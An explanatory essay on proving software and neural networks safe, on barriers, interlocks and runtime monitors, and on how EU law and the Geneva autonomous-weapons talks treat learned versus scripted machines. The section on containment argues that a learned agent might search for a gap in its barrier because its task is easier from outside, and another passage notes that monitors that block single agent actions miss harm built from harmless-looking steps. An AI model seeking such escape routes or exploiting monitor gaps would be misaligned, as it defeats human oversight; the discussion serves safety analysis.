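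The main obstacle to formal verification is the expert effort it requires, which *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) says keeps it rare in commercial systems. The paper studies how language models could construct the proofs. This is a good use for an unreliable model, because a separate program checks every step and rejects mistakes. But the checker cannot determine whether a specification the model wrote describes what people wanted.

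### Sixteen faults in three proved systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that already had proofs of correctness. Each system had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines and kept copies of the same data on several computers, which is notoriously hard to program correctly.

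The researchers found 16 faults:

- Eleven were in how the proved code dealt with the network, the disk and the computer's memory. Nine of these could make a server crash or hang.
- Three were in the tools used for verification. Two of them could lead the tools to accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications.

They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the difficult procedures for keeping the copies consistent, and found none. They found that such mistakes were common in mature systems without proofs.

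Verdi, for example, saved a copy of its data to disk after every 1,000 events. It removed the old copy before the new one was safely written, so a crash between those two steps destroyed the data. In another case, a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could make the lead server run out of one type of memory and crash. That code came from a proved program, but the proof did not cover memory use.

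One of the specification faults was in IronFleet, which correctly ignored duplicate requests even though its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A bank running the altered program could have made the same payment twice, even though the program had been verified. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and had not set out to prove this guarantee.

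The three systems were prototypes, so products might do better or worse. But the pattern resembles the failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance unit also met its specification. The code that connects the proved parts to everything else seems a good place to look for faults. It was typically a few hundred lines long, and a testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built for such code detected 13 of the 16 faults.

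### What can be proved about a neural network

Once a neural network stops learning, it is a fixed mathematical formula, so people can prove things about it too. Usually, they prove that every input within certain limits produces an output within certain limits.

Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two internal units calculate

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

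and its output is *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each unit separately can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a rough estimate gives a maximum of 2, which doesn't settle the question. A verification program then splits the problem. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, then *h*₁ is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover all the inputs, so *y* never exceeds 1.

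Each unit in a network can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools use rough estimates to avoid checking most of these cases separately.

The networks that made this research well known have 300 units each and belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. The table was replaced by 45 small networks that take up about 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements for these networks. One was that a network must not report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

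Some of the original checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) allowed just under two minutes for each of 186 checks on the same networks. These checks were one of 24 sets of problems in the main part of the competition, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

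The best tool in the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the required property in 1,982 and finding an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The largest network, which classified photographs, had 138 million parameters, up from 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. GPT-3 is more than 1,000 times larger than that photograph classifier. The competition also uses problems that researchers consider worth attempting. Its vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only about 70,000 parameters because their makers had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

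A typical requirement for an image classifier is that small changes to a picture do not change the answer. One of the competition's networks classified 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the set, a tool could prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Another network was trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, which is about 3% of the scale and much less than the change caused by fog or a muddy lens. It classified 57.2% of the pictures correctly, and a tool could prove that the answer would stay correct under those changes for 35.5%.

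The verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from a new, unfinished tool. The test problems include some with known answers, to catch such errors. Many tools also treat numbers as exact while computers round them, so a result very close to a limit may not hold on a real machine. Rounding contributed to the Patriot failure at Dhahran.

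### Why "behaves acceptably" is not a specification

The requirements for ACAS Xu are easy to write because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. If engineers could write that definition, they could use it as the program and would not need to train a network. Bensalem and colleagues similarly say that one reason for using machine learning is that some functions are impossible to program. The small-changes requirement avoids the problem by starting from pictures that people have labelled, so it covers only pictures almost identical to those.

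Language models are even harder to show to be safe. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs that are just twenty items long. Whether an answer is acceptable also often depends on facts outside the text. For example, the same insecure code is useful in a computer security class but harmful if a programmer installs it unknowingly, so no rule about the code alone can distinguish the two cases.

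One set of problems in the 2026 competition shows how much researchers have to leave out. It concerns chatbots that should recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A large language model turns each question into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The researchers generate differently worded versions of a question, draw a box around the resulting numbers and try to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A proof does not cover the large model, or any wording whose numbers fall outside the box.

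*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that existing verification methods can't readily be applied to these models, and proposes proving limits on the probability of harmful output instead. This would be useful for rare failures that ordinary sampling misses, but somebody would still have to decide which outputs count as harmful.

A scripted program for recognising pedestrians would lack a specification, just as a learned one does. Scripted machines are easier to prove safe partly because people mostly use them for tasks they can specify.

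### Fences, force limits and interlocks

Barriers can protect people from a machine whose program nobody has proved correct. A fence around a factory robot works whatever the robot's program does, if the fence is strong enough and out of the robot's reach. It doesn't protect people who have to go inside, for example to make repairs, and it can't be used for a robot that has to work among people.

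Limiting the force of a robot's motors can let people share a space with it. If the motors are too weak to push harder than 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, no instruction can override that limit. But the harm also depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 1 megapascal through a flat pad of one square centimetre, but 100 megapascals through a tip of one square millimetre, which could pierce skin. Even a weak grip can hurt a small child, and a robot that has to lift engines needs stronger motors.

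An interlock prevents one part of a machine from working unless another is in a safe position. A washing machine will not spin with its door open, and a switch on a robot's gate can cut power to the motors. A good interlock, like a railway's track circuit, responds to a broken wire as it would to a danger. An interlock does not protect people if someone bypasses the switch to save time, or if a danger remains after the power is off, such as a raised arm that can fall.

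All of these work best when they are separate from the main program, as the electrical interlocks on the Therac-20 were.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

When a fixed barrier is too restrictive, engineers can add a monitor, a small program that watches a complex controller and overrides it when necessary. Rueß and Burton give the example of emergency braking, where they define a set of safe situations and require that braking from any of them always leads to another.

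Suppose a delivery cart in a warehouse is driving towards a wall at speed *v*. Its brakes slow it by *b* metres per second every second, and up to *τ* seconds pass between a change in the distance and full braking. The cart needs a distance of

*vτ* + *v*² ÷ (2*b*)

to stop. If its motor limits it to 2 metres per second, *b* is 2 and *τ* is half a second, this comes to 1 + 1 = 2 metres. The monitor has one rule, which is to brake whenever the wall is less than 2 metres away.

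An engineer can prove that a cart never hits a wall without knowing anything about its controller, if a small monitoring program blocks the controller's commands once the wall is too close. The controller could be a few lines of script or a network with billions of parameters. This is the most promising way to use proof with learned systems, since only the monitor needs a specification.

The proof depends on the distance, the delay and the brakes. On a wet floor where *b* is only 1, the cart would hit the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. If a trained network supplies the distance, the proof is only as reliable as the network's estimate. If a person steps out 1 metre ahead, the proof does not apply, because the cart was never at a safe distance from that person.

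A monitor also needs a safe action to take, which is harder to find for an aircraft than for a cart. An override can itself be dangerous, as MCAS was on the 737 MAX. If a monitor often brakes for no reason, people may switch it off.

For AI agents that work with software, the equivalent is a program that checks each action before allowing it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such monitoring is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated commercial use. However, monitoring guarantees safety for only one step or a few. In an experiment the survey describes, tasks did not reliably end safely even when most of the individually unsafe actions were blocked. Harm can come from steps that look harmless separately. For example, the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 began with one agent creating a folder.

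### Why a contained script does not look for a way out

A barrier around an ordinary scripted machine has to withstand only what its program makes it do. A welding robot repeats the same path thousands of times a day. It will not reach a gap elsewhere in the fence, because no instruction sends the arm there and a failed movement does not lead it to try another. The gap matters only if a person walks through it or a breakdown throws the arm off its path.

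A system that searches for ways to reach an objective can make failure likely even when weaknesses are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 possible actions would get past a barrier. A script that repeats the same 50 harmless actions will never get out. A system that tries 30,000 different actions at random has a 95% chance of finding a way, and one that learns from its failures may need far fewer. Such a system might look for a way out simply because its task is easier to complete from outside.

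Scripts can also break out if people write them to, as computer worms show, and a hand-written planner could find a gap in a barrier if its model included that barrier. But investigators can read the worm's list of methods, and engineers can check what the planner's model contains.

This difference also affects what barrier tests show. If a scripted robot stays inside its fence for 10,000 hours, that is good evidence that it will stay inside for the next 10,000, as long as the equipment and surroundings stay the same. A learned agent may spend 10,000 hours on tasks it can complete and never test the limits of its environment. When it then receives an impossible task, it may try new actions, so the earlier record is weak evidence that the barrier will hold.

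## Where law and standards draw the line

A long accident-free record is weaker evidence of safety for a learned agent than for a scripted robot, so lawmakers have a reason to demand more from the makers of learned systems. They also have a reason to treat both kinds of machine alike, since a broken finger is the same injury whichever machine causes it. European law, the main standard for industrial robots and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons combine these reasons differently.

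| Rule | What brings a machine under it | What learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Inference, which includes learned systems and some hand-written ones | It usually settles that the Act applies |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Powered moving parts | An outside body must check some safety functions |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Being a product, including software | Courts consider it when they judge whether the product was defective |
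| ISO 10218 | Being a programmable industrial arm | Nothing about whether the standard applies |
| Geneva text on weapons | Being able to find and attack targets without an operator | Nothing about whether the text applies |

### Inference in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies only to what it defines as AI. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but need not, so the definition covers a frozen model as well as one that keeps learning.

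Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Act's definition of AI, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". That nearly describes a scripted machine. But the recital also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, which work from knowledge that people have written down. The Act therefore distinguishes AI from other software by whether it infers, which a program can do without having learned anything.

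The Moscow chess robot would probably have fallen outside the EU's AI Act even if it had been used in the EU. The routine that moved its arm was a fixed sequence. According to one second-hand report, the chess program was Rybka. If so, it chose moves by search, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude a very similar program.

### A hand-written planner on the border

The cleaning robot that hid dirty tiles under a cloth is harder to classify because programmers wrote everything in it except the plan it chose.

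The robot's maker could argue that people defined all the rules and the computer only carried them out. The Commission's guidelines also help the maker, because they exclude "classical heuristics". The Commission gives the example of a chess program that searches ahead, assumes that both players choose their best moves, and scores positions with a formula that needs no training data. The Commission says it excludes such systems because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output.

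A regulator could reply that the robot receives a camera's count of dirty tiles and works out what to do about them, which is what Article 3(1) describes. The guidelines list searching as one of the ways knowledge-based systems reason, and they treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI even though experts wrote their rules. The wording of the Act favors the regulator, but it is hard to see why searching for a cleaning plan should count as inference if searching for a chess move does not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

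Whether this robot counts as AI would hardly matter, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, and a robot that mops a kitchen floor would have almost none of those duties. It would matter a great deal for a planner that allocated benefits. The Act would require the planner's makers to manage its risks, keep records and arrange human oversight only if it counted as AI, even though the same people would depend on its decisions either way.

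### Machines with moving parts

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines mainly because they have powered moving parts. Manufacturers must assess the risks and either design moving parts to "prevent risks of contact which could lead to accidents" or fit guards or protective devices. The chess robot's gripper would have needed one or the other, whatever program controlled it. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". This requirement fits the case of the factory robot whose control computers researchers took over remotely.

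Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess those on a short list. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", as well as garage lifts for cars and cartridge-powered nail guns. Lawmakers evidently regarded learning in a safety function as one of several reasons for an outside check, along with physical dangers such as a car falling on a mechanic.

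Suppose a packaging robot has to stop when a hand comes near. If a light beam detects the hand, the manufacturer can do its own assessment of the device, provided it follows the relevant European standards. If a camera system detects the hand and keeps learning in the factory, an independent body has to examine it. The rule is less clear for a camera system whose network is frozen after training. A manufacturer could argue that this system doesn't need the independent check, because the regulation's term "self-evolving" suggests behaviour that changes in use. But the argument is weak, because the regulation's recitals justify the check partly by the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data, and a frozen network is still opaque and dependent on data.

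The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to be designed so that they don't make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space" and so that people can correct the machine at all times. A welding robot that repeats one path would rarely break the first rule unless it had a fault.

The AI Act originally also applied to AI in machinery safety functions, so manufacturers faced two overlapping sets of rules. The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The political agreement behind the Omnibus also left AI in machinery mainly to the machinery rules.

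### Industrial robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on the complete installation, including the tool the arm holds and the people who work near it. The standard defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm that moves along at least three axes, so an arm can qualify whether or not its software was trained.

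The new edition makes some requirements less demanding for a class of arms that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres a second. An arm within these limits can do less damage, whether its behaviour is scripted or learned. In the car industry, ISO 21448 similarly applies to any function that works as designed but is inadequate, however engineers produced it.

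Rules based on hazard can still leave gaps. ISO 10218 is for industrial settings, so a public chess match against children would be outside its scope even if the robot arm came from a factory. No standard had been written for the children, who had less training and smaller hands than factory workers.

### Liability after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lists software as a product, so someone injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Parents can reasonably expect a chess robot not to crush their child's finger, so the defence that the robot did exactly what it was programmed to do would not help its maker much.

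Courts must consider, among other circumstances, the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features". According to the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Without this rule, the maker of a product that keeps learning after sale might have argued that the product was safe when sold and became dangerous because of what it learned from its owner.

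Learning can also make a claim easier to prove. If a product is so technically complex that an injured person would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, a court may presume the defect. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of such complexity. A scripted program with millions of lines of code might qualify too.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of governmental experts adopted a report with elements for possible rules. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), paragraph 25 describes a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and "without intervention by a human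 being operating the system".

This description does not require learning. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The United States had taken a similar approach in a 2012 directive, which *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* identifies as the source of the most common definition. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

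The drafters also avoided tying the rules to AI elsewhere. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that they deleted a reference to AI models from a passage on bias so that states would not consider bias only there. But one precaution in the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did mention learning. States were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Turkey's statement before the adoption refers to a paragraph on mission parameters, so the adopted text probably kept some version of this rule.

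It is debatable whether a landmine fits the description. The sentence that EJIL: Talk! quotes does not mention mines, and the 2025 draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Rabechault and Zamora, in *'A moral red line'?*, that an antipersonnel mine is autonomous in one sense, because the victim's step sets it off. But a pressure plate does not identify anything about the person who steps on it. Acheson reports that some participants feared the word "identify" would narrow the description, and a government could use the word to argue that mines should be excluded. The Convention and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty already cover mines, though many countries with large armies never joined the latter.

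A basic drone that flies to preset coordinates is probably outside the description, because people choose its target. The chair's statement refers to a provision on a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the attack's planners have determined themselves. The description covers a weapon that chooses which tanks to attack when the planners specify only a category, such as any tank in a certain area. A weapon could make that choice without any training, by using a fixed rule that compares radar signals with a stored pattern.

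The description also leaves out some learned systems. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that the draft would not cover AI programs that recommend targets to people. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told Rabechault and Zamora that American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in the war against Iran in 2026. If one officer approved that many recommendations in a 12-hour shift, the officer would have about 43 seconds for each, less than the Patriot crew had for the British Tornado. The law would treat these as human decisions, even if the officer had no time to check any of them.

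### Whether a weapon must be predictable

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants countries to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that are unpredictable and those that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty uses almost the same words to define an antipersonnel mine. The proposal would therefore extend the idea behind the mine ban to weapons with cameras and computers, and a system that recognised people with great accuracy would still be illegal.

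The working paper would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The military nature of these objects doesn't change, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a weapon finds it.

The ICRC demands that both a weapon's functioning and its effects be predictable. The draft report of July 2026 required weapons to identify, select and attack targets in an adequately predictable way. It also prohibited their use if people could not anticipate and limit the effects as humanitarian law requires. Both rules are needed because a landmine functions very predictably and would pass the first, but nobody who lays one knows who will step on it.

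Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version omits the first rule's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version still restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

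Both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Its delegate argued that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm in war. He also wanted each state to decide how people should control them.

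Russia is right that existing law applies. An army that attacks civilians breaks that law whether it uses a rifle, a mine or a neural network. But the law doesn't specify how predictable a weapon has to be or how to test it, and engineers and officers need to know both before they use one. The claim that autonomous weapons could reduce harm may be true of some of them, but it would be easier to believe if makers had to demonstrate that their weapons were reliable.

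The Review Conference, which closed early on 21 November 2026, did not settle the dispute. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Convention works by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block it. The conference gave the experts two more years to work on an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members agreed to "develop" it because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, A News reported. The conference's president called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

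### Learning or hazard

The best argument for special rules on learned systems is that their dangers are harder to find. Inspectors can read a lift door's program and sometimes prove it safe, but they can't do that for a language model. So it makes sense to ask the makers of learned systems for more tests, more records and outside examination.

Limiting a law to AI also keeps it manageable. A law that covered all software able to affect people would apply to spreadsheets and thermostats, and regulators could not examine them all. Suppose they have time to check 100 products, and that 5% of 100 learned products and 1% of 1,000 scripted ones have a serious hidden fault. They would find five faults by checking all the learned products, but only one on average by checking 100 scripted ones at random.

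But they will then miss all ten faults in the scripted products, and those faults may be the ones that kill people. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a product's ability to learn is a better guide to where faults are hidden than to how much harm those faults will do.

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused serious harm with a very simple rule. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a program that divided a person's annual income evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with the benefits the person had received. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, so the program calculated that they had been overpaid. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people this way.

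People wrote that rule, and the computer only did the division. Under the EU's AI Act, a similar program would almost certainly not count as AI, whereas a trained model that helped a government reclaim benefits would be classed as high-risk. European data protection law would offer some protection, because it restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not the system learned. Drawing the legal line at learning is therefore less dangerous where other laws cover scripted machines, but someone has to check that they do.

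Drawing the legal line by technique also gives companies an incentive to choose their technique with the law in mind. That would sometimes improve safety, because if a company replaced an opaque network with a short list of rules, outsiders could read the program. However, the Robodebt rule was also short and easy to read, and stopping it still took years.

Drawing the legal line by hazard is difficult for general AI models, because the same model can write a poem or help with an attack, and nobody knows all its uses at release. The AI Act therefore presumes that a general model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is only a rough sign of danger, but tests based on weight, force and speed don't apply to a model.

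For machines with a known purpose, it is better to decide whether a rule applies based on the harm the machine could do, and how much evidence the maker must provide based on whether it learns. The Machinery Regulation comes closest to this, although its wording about frozen networks is unclear. The Geneva text covers weapons according to what they can do, but the final version dropped the requirements that would have done much to tie evidence to learning. The experts have until 2028 to restore those requirements, and any one of the 128 members can block that.
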